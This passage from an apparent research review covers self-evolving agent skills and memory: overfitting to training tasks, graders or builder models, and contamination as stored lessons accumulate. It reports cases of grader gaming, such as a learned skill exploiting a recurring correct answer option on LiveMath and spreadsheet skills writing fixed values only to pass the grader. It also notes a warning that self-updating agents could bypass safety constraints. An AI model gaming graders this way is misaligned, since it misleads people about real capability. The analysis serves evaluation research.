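Training lowers $\ell$, which makes an action more likely if $r$ is positive and less likely if it is negative. Suppose the evaluator first scores the placement in the compartment at 90, then at 20 once the larger object turns out not to fit. The reward drops from 0.8 to −0.6, so training discourages an action it would otherwise have encouraged. The scoring model also learns to predict the later reflections, so that it can recognize a similar mistake in advance.

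Hong and colleagues built two benchmarks for this. Tasks in Long-Horizon Household span several rooms and involve fitting objects into tight spaces, selecting the most suitable object, carrying out preparations in a particular order, or a combination of these. In Cupboard Fitting, a simulated robot arm must place objects in a cupboard with several compartments. The table shows the percentage of household tasks the agent completed and the percentage of objects it fitted into the cupboard.

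| Version | Fitting | Selection | Preparation | Hybrid | Household average | Cupboard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 44.7 | 32.4 | 31.7 | 25.8 | 33.7 | 60.2 |
| No scoring before acting | 33.5 | 5.9 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 11.5 | 53.5 |
| No learning after acting | 6.4 | 11.8 | 19.0 | 12.9 | 12.5 | 45.2 |
| Neither | 0 | 17.6 | 11.1 | 12.9 | 10.4 | 44.5 |

The full method also did much better on the household tasks than Reflexion (9.9%) and GPT-5 without learning (20.7%). The method takes about three times as long per step, but extra time does not explain the gain, because an agent with neither part did no better when it had three times as many steps.

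Hong and colleagues conclude that the two parts depend on each other. On average, neither part alone helped much on the household tasks, and on preparation tasks the agent that learned without first scoring its options did worse than the agent with neither part. They suggest that the learning agent was learning from badly chosen actions. But the percentages fit only two successes against seven out of 63. An agent with neither part scored 12.9% on hybrid tasks in one comparison and 6.45% in another, so a difference of a few tasks means little.

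For placing objects, learning after acting seems to help even without the scoring step. It raised scores from 44.5% to 53.5% on the cupboard task and from 0% to 33.5% on fitting tasks. The 33.5% may be unreliable because it doesn't match a whole number of tasks out of 47, as all the other fitting scores do.

Direct evidence also suggests that waiting to judge an action helps. The agent completed 33.7% of the household tasks when it learned from the evaluator's later judgments, compared with 15.6% when it learned from comments made immediately after every step. The immediate version also required about four times as much computation. Because it updated the weights much more often, the timing of the judgments may not explain the entire difference.

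People who checked the evaluator's reflections rated at least 95% of them as factually correct, right about the cause and useful. Replacing them with human-written reflections made little difference. In one set of unfamiliar scenes, success rose from 19.5% to 21.9%, or by one task out of 41. Models did far worse at finding the decisive step on Who&When, but this evaluator's task is easier because it comments on one action at a time and is given the scene before and after, along with whether the action worked.

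The method can still overfit. Before deployment, the model trains on example trajectories written by GPT-5, which teach it the format of actions and reflections. With three times as many examples, the agent without reflection improved from 10.4% to 15.9%, but the full method fell from 33.6% to 20.7%. After three passes through the larger set, the full method fell to 7.5%. Hong and colleagues think the model had been fitted too closely to GPT-5's reasoning to adapt well afterwards.

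The agent earned all of these scores on tasks during which it was changing its own weights, so they show that it can recover from mistakes within a task, but not whether the changed weights would help with the next one. Without any extra training on the real robot, the method also worked on a real robot arm, which fitted 40.6% of the objects into a cupboard instead of 13.1%. But a person cannot read a change in the weights the way they can read an edited skill. Hong and colleagues warn that an agent that updates itself in use might develop strategies that bypass safety constraints.

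### Checking lessons before reuse

*ELITE* (Wei, Xia and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for household agents that work from images. The system stores its lessons without testing them. After each task, a model receives the trajectory and the outcome. It extracts steps to repeat if the task succeeded, or the cause of the failure and advice on how to avoid it if the task failed. The model then compares the new lesson with all the stored lessons and decides whether to add, revise or remove an entry. This can catch duplicates and contradictions. But the model judges only the text, so a plausible false lesson can get through, and a wrong diagnosis can lead the model to revise a correct entry.

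For each new task, the agent writes a rough plan and retrieves the four lessons whose original plans were most similar to it. In one example, the agent has to put a clean plate on the counter. Without lessons, it tries to clean the plate before putting it in the sink. With lessons from tasks about a spatula and a washcloth, it puts the plate in the sink first and succeeds. The lessons transfer because sinks work the same way for all three objects.

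The agent learned as it worked and saw each task only once, so any improvement had to come from other tasks. With Qwen2.5-VL-72B, success on one set of EmbodiedBench household tasks rose from 52% to 61%. It was 55% when the system stored raw reflections without consolidating them, and 56% when the agent received all stored lessons rather than a selection. In another comparison, on long tasks, the agent completed an average of 62% of the work with randomly chosen lessons, about the same as the 61% it completed with an empty store, so the benefit depended on finding relevant lessons.

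Wei and colleagues also report that success on long tasks rose from 49% to 66% after the agent had learned from 50 tasks. This figure includes tasks that had already contributed lessons, so it reflects both repair on those tasks and transfer to others. They warn that flawed knowledge could spread through such a system and that safety-critical uses would require rigorous validation.

*Innata-0* describes a system that does test its lessons. One model controls the robot, while an agent checks its progress and takes over if something goes wrong. For each task the agent has a "verify" skill, which lists visible signs of failure, and a "recover" skill, which describes what to do about them. The system develops both in simulation:

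1. After a failed attempt, the agent looks for the earliest visible sign of trouble and for a point at which it could still have stepped in. The sign must be something that it could have observed at the time.
2. It replays the attempt from that point and tries possible repairs. It keeps a repair only if the repair produces the intended result, and it also records which repairs failed.
3. It replaces details such as exact coordinates with general descriptions, so that the skill can work in other scenes.
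4. It tests the revised skills on fresh configurations of the task before adopting them. Once a configuration has contributed to a revision, the system no longer counts it as held-out.

During real use, the skills stay fixed and the agent cannot replay anything. This procedure tests a diagnosis by requiring the repair to work where the failure occurred and the resulting skill to work in scenes it was not derived from.

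The researchers ran four rounds of this process and then tested the system in new simulated scenes. On RoboCasa365, a set of kitchen tasks, adding the agent raised the success rate from 60.2% to 65.4% over 2,500 attempts. The biggest gain, from 32.4% to 43.6%, was on multi-step tasks classed as unseen. On a second benchmark, RoboDojo-Sim, the average success rate rose from 15.98% to 24.17%.

It is unclear how much of this came from the lessons, because the agent also had its own checks and recovery tools. *Innata-0* includes no comparison with an agent that had the same tools but no evolved skills. The tasks were "unseen" only in the sense that the controlling model had not trained on them. The agent had practiced each one in 20 other scenes, five in each round. The result is therefore good evidence of transfer to new scenes, but not to new kinds of task.

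The agent also seems to have taken over when it didn't need to. On the unseen multi-step tasks, the controlling model succeeded 32.4% of the time on its own. With the agent watching, it finished 26.3% of the tasks without intervention, and another 17.3% succeeded after the agent stepped in. The share finished without intervention also fell in the other two groups of tasks, from 56.1% to 50.6% and from 88.4% to 85.8%. Some of this may be random variation between runs, but the agent probably mistook some attempts that were going well for failures. Its interventions still rescued more attempts than they spoiled.

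## Skills fitted to a training batch, a grader or one model

A skill built from a batch of tasks may fit only that batch, just as a lesson from one failure may fit only that task. The skill can also be overfit to the program that grades the answers or the model used to build it.

Testing on new tasks can reveal a skill that fits only its training batch. It often misses a skill fitted to the grader, because the same grader scores the new tasks. It also can't show how the skill will work with a different model.

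### The gap between training and test scores

Let $a_{\text{train}}(s)$ be the agent's score with skill $s$ on the tasks used to build the skill, and $a_{\text{test}}(s)$ its score on held-out tasks. The simplest measure of overfitting is the difference:

$$\Delta(s) = a_{\text{test}}(s) - a_{\text{train}}(s)$$

A gap of −10 means the agent scores ten points lower on the held-out tasks. In *SkillBoost*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) used this gap to compare their method with SkillOpt and Trace2Skill. SkillBoost groups failures by cause, drafts several repairs to the responsible parts of the skill, and accepts a repair only if it fixes more tasks than it breaks. The table shows test scores on ALFWorld, with the gap in brackets.

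| Backbone | No skill | Trace2Skill | SkillOpt | SkillBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.6 | 85.3 (−6.7) | 89.8 (−2.9) | 92.9 (+1.6) |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 71.2 | 74.9 (−7.8) | 75.4 (−3.3) | 82.0 (+0.7) |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 60.6 | 67.7 (−8.3) | 72.1 (−1.9) | 87.5 (+0.8) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 55.2 | 59.6 (−11.1) | 60.5 (−5.5) | 64.3 (−1.0) |
| Kimi K2.6 | 63.5 | 64.7 (−5.3) | 68.1 (−2.6) | 70.1 (−1.2) |

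Trace2Skill's skills overfit the most, with gaps from −5.3 to −11.1, but they still raised the test score of all five models.

Some gaps were larger on the other benchmarks. Trace2Skill's gap reached −17.7 on BFCL-v4, which tests function calls over several turns of conversation. SkillOpt's gap reached −26.7 on LiveMathematicianBench (LiveMath), a set of multiple-choice questions about recent theorems. SkillBoost's gaps stayed between −3.8 and +2.5 throughout.

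The gap also depends on how hard each set of tasks is. If the test tasks are harder than the training tasks, even an agent without a skill will have a negative gap. Lin and colleagues do not give training scores without a skill, so readers can't subtract this effect. Comparing methods on the same model and benchmark is safer, because task difficulty should affect them about equally. With DeepSeek V4 Pro on ALFWorld, for example, the difference between one method's gap of −11.1 and another's of −1.0 is hard to attribute to task difficulty.

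Comparing test scores with and without the skill gives stronger evidence, since it measures what a user would gain or lose. On BFCL-v4, Trace2Skill lowered Qwen 3.6 Plus's test score from 50.7 to 24.0. The gap of −17.7 between training and test implies a training score of 41.7, so the skill may have hurt performance on the training tasks too. SkillOpt's gap for the same model was smaller, at −7.0, but its skill lowered the test score by 19.4 points. Overfitting may not explain all of these drops. Skills written by experts lowered the BFCL-v4 scores of four of the five models, so perhaps almost any extra instructions hurt performance on this benchmark.

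A method with a larger gap can also score higher on the test. With Kimi K2.6 on SpreadsheetBench, a set of spreadsheet-editing tasks, SkillBoost had a gap of −3.8 and a test score of 62.5, while SkillOpt had a gap of −2.1 and a test score of 60.4.

SkillBoost's designers ran these tests themselves, but *Beyond Endpoint Performance* evaluated the method independently. In its tests, SkillOpt and a related method, SkillGrad, improved on tasks similar to the training tasks, but on less familiar tasks they did worse than an agent that learned nothing. SkillBoost improved on both, though its gain on the less familiar tasks was about a third of its gain on the similar ones.

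### How much of a training gain survives

One can correct for the difficulty of the tasks by running the agent without a skill on both sets. Piao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Do Self-Evolving Skills Generalize to Held-Out Tasks?*, define a skill's retention as its gain on the test tasks minus its gain on the training tasks, with both gains measured against no skill, written $\varnothing$. Rearranging the terms shows that this is the gap with the skill minus the gap without it:

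$$\text{Retention}(s) = \Delta(s) - \Delta(\varnothing)$$

One study tested five self-evolving methods, plus a skill that a model writes once and never revises, on six benchmarks. Of the 36 results, 21 showed a gain on the training tasks. Five of those kept the whole gain on the test tasks, 13 kept part of it, and three kept none. EvoSkill, which grows a folder of skills, had both the best retention (+3.4 points on one biomedical benchmark) and the worst (−15.0 points on SpreadsheetBench).

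Ten of the 36 test scores were below the score with no skill. Two of these came from skills that had helped on the training tasks. The other eight came from skills that hadn't, so training scores alone would have been enough to reject those skills.

Two edits from one SkillOpt run show why a higher training score can't rule out overfitting. In the second round, SkillOpt added general checks, such as confirming that all required files exist. The training score rose by 2.5 points and the test score by 10. In the ninth round, it changed an instruction to create a summary file when one is required, so that the instruction applied to every task. The training score rose by 5 points, but the test score fell by 5.

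A language model that scored finished skills from their text alone agreed with the test results about which skill was better in 108 of 126 pairs. But it predicted the effects of single edits poorly, and it judged both of the edits above to be harmful.

Piao and colleagues' own method, GSO, stores only a general guide to writing skills, not task details. It writes a new skill for each task and then discards it. GSO had the highest score on all six benchmarks, by 4.3 to 22.5 points. However, its agent also checked its output and could retry once, which the other agents could not, so the design of the skill may not account for the whole lead.

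A method can also fit a small set of tasks by luck, without learning anything about them. In *Does Your Generalist Skill Optimizer Really Incentivize Agentic Tasks?*, Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested 16 skills from three optimizers, which kept edits that did well on development sets of at most 30 tasks. All the skills started from the same hand-written skill, and on the test tasks they averaged just 0.1 points above it. When Zhou and colleagues simulated the selection process with candidates identical to the original skill, selection alone produced apparent gains as large as those the optimizers had reported.

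Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of solving each of 30 tasks. Its score will have a standard deviation of about 9 points between runs. If a method tests four identical copies of a skill and keeps the best score, that score will be about 9 points too high on average. Real development sets include tasks that the agent always or never solves, which reduces this bias but doesn't eliminate it.

A held-out test can also miss overfitting if its tasks closely resemble the training tasks. *SkillEvoReg* (2026) reports a SkillOpt run on SpreadsheetBench that ended with a score of 61.67% on ordinary test tasks and 37.50% on similar tasks with more varied workbooks. Earlier in the run the gap was only 7.5 points, so the difficulty of the varied workbooks alone does not explain the final 24-point gap.

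### A shortcut that raised the test score

Jin and colleagues studied what a skill's gain consists of. They ran the same 1,872 test tasks with different combinations of model, skill, harness and computing budget, usually three times each. Each comparison changed only one of these. The agent had no skill, a skill written in a single call, a SkillOpt skill or a Trace2Skill skill.

The harness has four levels. The simplest uses the benchmark's own prompt. The second adds a standard format for answers or tool calls, the third reports errors and allows up to three retries, and the fourth prompts the agent for one final revision. The agent never receives feedback on whether its answer was correct.

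On SQuAD, a set of questions about supplied passages, an 18-word skill asking for the shortest possible answer raised Qwen3.5-9B's score from 10.7% to 76.9% with the simplest harness. With the third harness, which prompts the model again if its answer is in the wrong format, the same skill added only 2.2 points. Without the skill, 96.1% of responses with the simplest harness already contained the right answer, usually inside a longer phrase that the grader rejected, so the skill helped by changing how the model presented its answers.

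On LiveMath, a skill exploited a pattern in the answers. One answer option recurs across many questions and is correct whenever it appears. It appears in 53 of the 124 test questions. Trace2Skill, with Qwen3.5-9B as the model, produced a skill that includes a rule for picking this option. On the 53 questions, the skill raised Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy from 11.2% to 71.5%. On the other 71, accuracy fell from 52.7% to 43.7%. The averages without and with the skill are

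$$\frac{53 \times 11.2 + 71 \times 52.7}{124} \approx 35.0, \qquad \frac{53 \times 71.5 + 71 \times 43.7}{124} \approx 55.6.$$

The model became worse at the questions where it couldn't use the shortcut, so its gain of more than 20 points doesn't mean it got better at mathematics.

The skill's overall effect depends on how often the option appears. If it appears in a fraction $q$ of the questions, the average changes by $60.3q - 9.0(1-q)$ points, which is positive only if $q$ is above about 13%. In this test, $q$ was 43%. On an exam without the recurring option, the skill would probably lower the average by about nine points.

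The usual safeguards, a validation set and a held-out test, did not catch this. Trace2Skill kept the skill because it raised the validation score from three correct answers out of ten to eight. The held-out test also showed a large gain because its questions contained the same recurring option. Jin and colleagues found the loss only by scoring the questions with and without the option separately.

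A nearly unchanged average can hide the same pattern. With this skill, Claude Sonnet 5 gained 6.6 points on the questions with the option and lost 4.9 on the others, and the two effects cancelled out almost exactly.

Jin and colleagues divided the questions after seeing the results, and they did not test the skill without its rule about the option. Other parts of the 2,603-word skill may therefore have contributed to the gain or the loss. Still, the skill explicitly draws attention to the option, and the gain appears just where such a rule would help.

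Fitting the grader is not always so clearly a mistake. On SpreadsheetBench, SkillBoost learned to calculate results in Python and write them into the cells as fixed values, never as formulas. The library that the agent uses can't evaluate formulas, so the grader would read an empty value from a cell containing one. Fixed values pass the grader, but a user who later changes a number in the sheet might be annoyed that the total stays the same. More test tasks with the same grader would not reveal this problem. A test would have to change an input and check whether the results update.

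### A skill that broke another model

The same study also tested Qwen3.5-9B's skills with three stronger models. One SkillOpt skill was for Hotpot Context, whose questions require combining facts from several supplied paragraphs. At the second harness level, GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy on these questions fell from 62.0% without the skill to 13.6% with it.

With the skill, the model still gave a correct answer somewhere in 74.1% of its responses, compared with 76.8% without it. But the skill led the model to fill the answer field with a worksheet of extracted facts and checks instead of the short answer required for grading.

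The richer harnesses did not help, and the score fell slightly to 12.2%. The third harness prompts the model again only if the answer field is missing or invalid, and a field containing a worksheet passed that check. The fourth prompts the model to revise its response without indicating that the answer was wrong. The skill was still in the model's context, and nothing there indicated that the worksheet was a mistake.

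Jin and colleagues describe this as overfitting to the model that built the skill. Their other results make that less clear, because the skill didn't fit its builder well either. With the same harness, it lowered Qwen3.5-9B's own score from 59.3% to 44.0%, and the share of its responses containing a correct answer fell from 66.1% to 51.6%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained two points with the skill, and Sonnet 5 barely changed. The collapse does show that the same text can affect models very differently, and that one can't predict the effect from a model's strength.

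### Skills that did transfer

Another SkillOpt skill from the same study is a better example of a gain that partly carried over. It was for UCSB SOP, a benchmark in which agents follow long operating procedures, and it added a missing check before a payment that would otherwise fail without an error message. Averaged over the four harnesses, Qwen3.5-9B gained about 11.4 points and the three stronger models gained 3.6. Those models started with higher scores, so they probably needed the advice less.

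The LiveMath skill shows a steeper drop, from a gain of 20.6 points for Qwen3.5-9B to an average of 4.0 for the others.

Lin and colleagues tested transfer in the other direction, from a strong model to others. They optimized skills with Claude Opus 4.6 and gave them to DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6. The transferred skill beat a human-written one in all eight comparisons, but that is a weak baseline because some human-written skills did worse than no skill. The next table uses their main results to compare the transferred skills with no skill and with a skill that SkillBoost optimized for the receiving model.

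| Benchmark | Model | No skill | Skill from Claude Opus 4.6 | Skill for the model itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 55.2 | 55.5 | 64.3 |
| ALFWorld | Kimi K2.6 | 63.5 | 66.1 | 70.1 |
| SpreadsheetBench | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49.6 | 71.1 | 80.0 |
| SpreadsheetBench | Kimi K2.6 | 45.0 | 53.5 | 62.5 |
| LiveMath | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28.0 | 31.2 | 46.4 |
| LiveMath | Kimi K2.6 | 40.0 | 44.8 | 50.4 |
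| BFCL-v4 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.3 | 35.0 | 44.6 |

The missing combination is Kimi K2.6 on BFCL-v4. Lin and colleagues report two quite different scores for the human-written skill there (12.5 and 24.3), so the runs don't seem comparable.

All seven transferred skills beat having no skill but did worse than a skill made for the model using them. Much of the benefit carried over on SpreadsheetBench, but very little did on LiveMath. The LiveMath skill had raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 28.6 to 76.0, but it added only 3.2 points for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 4.8 for Kimi K2.6. It also beat human-written skills by 6 and 14 points on OlympiadBench, a different set of mathematics problems, so probably not everything in it was specific to LiveMath.

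Skills can also move between harnesses. Yang and colleagues exchanged LiveMath skills between two coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. A skill from Codex added 1.6 points in Claude Code, and one from Claude Code added 12.8 in Codex. Both tests used the same benchmark, so a shortcut in the answer options could have transferred along with any real improvement. Their spreadsheet skill also transferred, and it too included advice about writing fixed values, which would help in any harness with the same grader.

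A skill has transferred to a second model if that model scores higher with the skill than without it. *SkillAdam* (2026) describes moving skills from GPT-5.5 to the smaller GPT-5.4-mini and reports how much of the original score the smaller model retains. Suppose GPT-5.5 scores 80 with a skill and GPT-5.4-mini scores 60 with it. The smaller model retains 75% of the score, but if it also scores 60 without the skill, nothing has transferred. *SkillAdam* also lists the no-skill scores needed to check this.

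Other transfer tests had worse results. Zhou and colleagues built skills with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, then moved them to GPT-6 Luna or to another benchmark. The skills' benefits did not carry over, but most of their extra cost did, because the agent still followed instructions that made it take more steps.

### Short human-written skills and missing facts

An evolved skill should beat both no skill and a few lines that a person could write in minutes. In Jin and colleagues' study, Trace2Skill started from human-written skills of 17 to 85 words. On five of seven benchmarks, the evolved skill did not beat the human-written one on the validation tasks, so the method kept the human-written one.

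Jin and colleagues also ran the rejected versions on the test tasks. The evolved skill scored 12.8 points below the human-written one on the operating procedures, but 11.6 points above it on Hotpot questions that required searching Wikipedia. Most of the other differences were small or uncertain. SkillOpt's skills scored 10 to 15 points below the human-written ones on three question-answering benchmarks.

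Some of the short skills may succeed because they draw on knowledge of the grader. A person who knows that SQuAD accepts only short answers can say so in one sentence, while a learning method has to infer it from failures.

Using a stronger model to build the skills gave mixed results. When GPT-5.6 Sol replaced Qwen3.5-9B as the builder for the operating procedures, Trace2Skill's skill beat the human-written one by 5.4 points, but SkillOpt's scored 6.0 points lower than the one it had built with Qwen3.5-9B. Each method produced only one skill per builder, so another run might have turned out differently.

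Jin and colleagues argue that learning from experience has a more basic limit. A skill can contain only what the agent's attempts and scores reveal. If the agent needs a fact it has never encountered, studying its failures more carefully won't supply it.

One test used Qwen3.5-9B on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions where facts about one subject rarely help with a question about another. The model answered 5.0% correctly without a skill and 6.3% with a skill containing 90 other questions and their answers, a difference that could be chance.

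The argument is less of an obstacle for agents that explore, because the limit applies only to facts the agent cannot observe. A household agent learns a new fact when it opens a drawer, and some of what it learns, such as how a sink works, is useful in other kitchens.

A skill can still help an agent recognize that it lacks information. Jin and colleagues wrote one that told the model to answer only if it recalled the fact, and otherwise to say that it didn't know and suggest a search query. Wrong answers fell from 263 out of 300 to 45, but correct answers also fell, from 5.0% to 2.0%. When the researchers responded to each suggested query with passages from a search, accuracy rose to 60.0%. The search covered the pages that the benchmark cites as sources, so an open web search would probably do worse. Supplying the passages with every question, without any skill, raised accuracy further,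 to 72.0%.

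## Why performance can fall as lessons accumulate

In several experiments, the agent's success rose with the first lessons it stored from its attempts, then fell as more accumulated. In *When Self-Evolution Backfires*, Shang, Xu and colleagues (2026) use the term "contamination" for this kind of harm, in which faulty stored skills damage both the agent's later behavior and the skills it writes later.

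### Three routes to decline

A single skill can mislead the agent. Let $R(M, x)$ be the success rate on task $x$ of an agent with the skill library $M$. Shang and colleagues measure the effect of adding a set of skills $A$ by the change in that rate:

$$g(A, x) = R(M \cup A, x) - R(M, x)$$

A skill $s$ is individually contaminating on a task $x$ if $g(\{s\}, x) < 0$. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports an example from a WebShop agent. One workflow stored in the agent's memory led it to keep clicking through pages of results when it should have bought a product, and deleting that workflow raised the success rate. If the agent succeeded in 60% of attempts without the workflow and 40% with it, $g$ would be −0.2.

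Skills can also be harmless separately and harmful together, which Shang and colleagues call combinatorial contamination:

$$g(\{a\}, x) \ge 0, \quad g(\{b\}, x) \ge 0, \quad \text{but} \quad g(\{a, b\}, x) < 0.$$

Suppose a household agent is allowed 30 steps for a task that usually takes 20. One lesson is to check every drawer before leaving a room, which adds six steps. Another is to inspect the destination before searching for the object, which adds six more. With either lesson the agent finishes in 26 steps, but with both it needs 32 and runs out. The two lessons don't contradict each other, and testing them one at a time would not reveal the problem. Testing every pair in a library of 100 lessons would require 4,950 combinations, and some conflicts may involve three lessons or more.

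*SkillFusion* (2026) measured how much such interactions can reduce success on 164 programming problems. Success averaged 82.3% with a single skill. It fell to 71.6% when the agent's skills contained a hard conflict, 75.8% when they repeated each other and 77.6% when they contained competing preferences. With all three problems at once, it fell to 63.1%. *One Skill Too Many* (2026) distinguishes two ways that skills for the same job can compete. In substitution, the agent uses the other skill instead of the intended one. In interference, it uses the intended skill, but the other one changes the result.

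Finally, a faulty skill can shape the skills written after it. In Shang and colleagues' system, the agent attempts a set of tasks in each round $r$, and a model then writes new skills $S_r$ from the trajectories. The model has the old library in its context as it writes:

$$S_r \sim \pi(\cdot \mid M_{r-1}), \qquad M_r = M_{r-1} \cup S_r$$

An error in $M_{r-1}$ can therefore reappear in $S_r$. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes a less direct path. An agent follows a faulty rule, its trajectory records the resulting mistakes, and a model that later studies the trajectory can write a similar rule, even if someone has deleted the original. For example, the agent with the false lesson about leaving objects on the nearest counter would never open a closed container, so a model reading its trajectories might conclude that the containers in this kitchen don't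 open.

Wang and colleagues looked for such inheritance in the records of six experiments. They flagged a lesson if the agent's success rate was at least five points lower when it had retrieved the lesson than when it had not. In most of the experiments, lessons descended from a flagged lesson were more likely to be flagged themselves. But this association doesn't prove inheritance, because if one type of task is hard, the old and new lessons about it will both tend to appear in failed attempts, even if both are correct.

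### The rise and fall on Terminal-Bench 2

When these effects add up, the success rate rises until the library reaches a critical size and then declines. Shang and colleagues call this systemic contamination and observed it on 50 command-line tasks from the Terminal-Bench 2 benchmark. The agent attempted each task three times in each of five rounds. The system stored every skill the model wrote and put the whole library in the agent's prompt. The table gives success rates in percent.

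| Round | Skills | All 50 tasks | 31 medium tasks | 17 hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | 3 | 46 | 52 | 35 |
| 1 | 35 | 48 | 48 | 41 |
| 2 | 68 | 60 | 65 | 53 |
| 3 | 105 | 62 | 65 | 47 |
| 4 | 141 | 52 | 52 | 47 |
| 5 | 179 | 50 | 55 | 35 |

The final library was still slightly better than the three hand-written skills in the top row, but most of the earlier gain had gone.

The other two tasks were easy ones that the agent always solved during the five rounds. The exact position of the peak is uncertain, because adding up the results for the three difficulty levels gives 62% for round two and 60% for round three, the reverse of the reported totals. The library may therefore have worked best with 68 skills rather than 105.

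The fall is also less certain than it looks in the table. The 95% confidence intervals are about 30 points wide, so those for the best and last rounds overlap heavily. Chance could also produce the shape of the curve, although Shang and colleagues argue that it could not. If the library had no effect and the five scores came in random order, they would rise to a single peak and then fall in 14 of the 120 possible orders, or about 12% of the time. On the other hand, the agent attempted the same tasks in every round, which removes one large source of variation, and the 12-point drop is six tasks. A real decline seems likely, but the library was grown only once, and a second run might peak in a different round or fall less.

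The lessons came from these same 50 tasks, which makes the fall more striking, because the agent got worse at tasks it had already studied several times. But the result doesn't show whether it also got worse at new tasks. Shang and colleagues set aside 25 test tasks but give no overall score on them for the library that accepted every skill.

Shang and colleagues also tested that library on a second benchmark, InterCode NL2Bash, which asks for a single command that carries out a written instruction. The agent solved 57.5% of the 200 tasks with the three starting skills and 65.5% with all 179 learned ones. The library was clearly useful on these short tasks, even though it had lost most of its value on long ones. They suggest that short tasks use few skills and give errors little chance to build up. They didn't test the round-three library on this benchmark, and it may have done even better.

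### Deleting skills or restoring an earlier library

Shang and colleagues argue that contamination is irreversible. They put the fall in performance at 12.3 points, from 62.3% to 50.0%, and tested their claim by trying to clean up the final library. Deleting the eight skills they had identified as harmful recovered 1.7 points. Also deleting all the descendants of those skills recovered another 5.0 points, which left 5.6 unexplained.

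One chain of skills began with advice about git, a program that tracks changes to code. In round three, the model wrote a faulty skill about resolving conflicts between versions. In round four, it derived two more skills from that one, about merging and rebasing. Deleting the round-three skill left these two in place, and the agent still failed four of seven git-related test tasks.

The example makes it plausible that deleting only the source of an error is not enough. The measurements are rough, though, because on 50 tasks, 1.7 points is less than one task and 5.0 points is two or three.

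More importantly, the clean-up tests don't show that the damage is irreversible. The agent's weights never changed, so its expected success depends only on the library in its prompt. Loading a saved copy of the round-three library would return the agent to its round-three state. Without a saved copy, one could rebuild that library by deleting the 74 skills added in rounds four and five, because the system only ever added skills and the original 105 were still among the 179. Shang and colleagues did not test this. The agent should recover, though a rerun might score a little below 62%, since the best of five noisy scores is probably somewhat lucky.

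Their definition of a descendant may explain part of the unrecovered 5.6 points. It includes every skill that the model wrote while the harmful skill was in its context. Since the model saw the whole library, this covers every skill from later rounds. If the clean-up followed the definition literally, it removed useful skills along with harmful ones.

Deleting a faulty lesson does not remove the lessons derived from it or the old trajectories. But the derived lessons can also be deleted, so Wang and colleagues conclude that the remaining influence "need not be irreversible".

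Restoring an old version is already practical. *ChronoMem* (Su, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that saves a complete copy of an agent's memory after every change. When a user asks in ordinary language to undo something, the system finds the matching version, and the agent reads only that version from then on. The system stores memories of conversations rather than skills, but the same method would work for any library stored as text. Restoring a version cannot undo what the agent has done since it was saved, such as sending an email.

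Restoring an earlier version of the library discards any useful lessons the agent learned after it, and someone has to notice the decline and work out which version to restore. The old library may also contain skills that would cause the same problem again. The faulty git skill dates from round three, so an agent that resumed learning from that round's library could go wrong in much the same way. This is a good reason to test skills before storing them, as Shang and colleagues propose, even though restoring an old version can undo the damage.

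### Damage from repeated rewriting

Shang and colleagues' system never edited a skill after storing it. Many other agents rewrite old lessons as new experience comes in, and Zhang and colleagues found that this can spoil even lessons drawn from good evidence.

One experiment used ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few examples and applies it to a new case. GPT-5.4 had solved 19 of these puzzles without memory. A model then wrote lessons from the correct solutions to the same puzzles, updating the memory after each one. After ten passes, GPT-5.4 could solve only 10 of the 19. When the model wrote its lessons from all the solutions at once, GPT-5.4 solved 18. The model had no failures to misdiagnose, so the errors must have arisen when it wrote the lessons.

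Choosing puzzles that the model had just solved exaggerates the fall, because some of those successes were lucky. A fairer test, which was larger and used ten runs, still showed a fall of 20 points. On 33 puzzles that it could often solve, GPT-5.4 averaged 58.5% without memory, 55.1% after one pass of updates and 38.5% after ten.

In another experiment, the model updated its memory after each of 400 puzzles, and GPT-5.4 then attempted new puzzles of the same types. Zhang and colleagues changed what the model could do during an update:

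| How the model updated the memory | Accuracy on new puzzles |
|---|---|
| No memory | 38.6 |
| Could rewrite existing lessons | 43.2 |
| Could only add lessons | 50.0 |
| Could add and delete lessons | 64.0 |
| Could only add lessons, without seeing earlier ones | 70.0 |
| Stored the solutions themselves, with no lessons | 76.6 |

Hiding the old lessons from the model raised accuracy from 50.0% to 70.0%, which is the most direct evidence that old lessons can corrupt new ones. The model received the same solutions in the same order, and nothing else differed. But hiding the old lessons did not help when the model updated its memory less often, processing eight puzzles at a time. Halfway through, accuracy was 56% with them hidden and 58% with them visible. Old lessons also help a model place new material and avoid repeating itself.

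Deletion worked well in this experiment, raising accuracy from 50.0% to 64.0%. Nobody had to trace which lesson descended from which.

Stronger models' scores also fell after peaking. Zhang and colleagues gave four of these models full control of their own memory, including the ability to inspect, revise and delete entries. GPT-5.5 scored 78% without memory, peaked at 80% and then fell to 68%. Claude Sonnet 5 went from 40% to 58% to 48%, GLM 5.2 from 22% to 44% to 22%, and DeepSeek V4 Pro from 28% to 40% to 18%. Picking the highest of several scores makes any later decline look larger, and each score covers only 50 puzzles. Still, three of the four models ended no better than they had scored without memory.

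If stored lessons cause the trouble, an agent might do better to write lessons for the task at hand and then discard them. Wang and colleagues built such an agent. It keeps its trajectories and their outcomes, and for each new task it either reads the relevant trajectories directly or has a model turn them into temporary advice. They compared it with a version that stored the advice for later use:

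| Backbone and benchmark | Advice discarded | Advice stored |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout, ALFWorld | 54.7 | 26.7 |
| Llama-4-Scout, WebShop | 46.3 | 34.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, ALFWorld | 96.0 | 92.7 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, WebShop | 54.0 | 47.3 |

These are scores on held-out tasks, averaged over three runs. Storing the advice hurt performance in all four cases and hurt the weaker model most. The comparison doesn't show why, because stored advice adds both possible errors and extra text, either of which could lower performance.

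### False content or too much text

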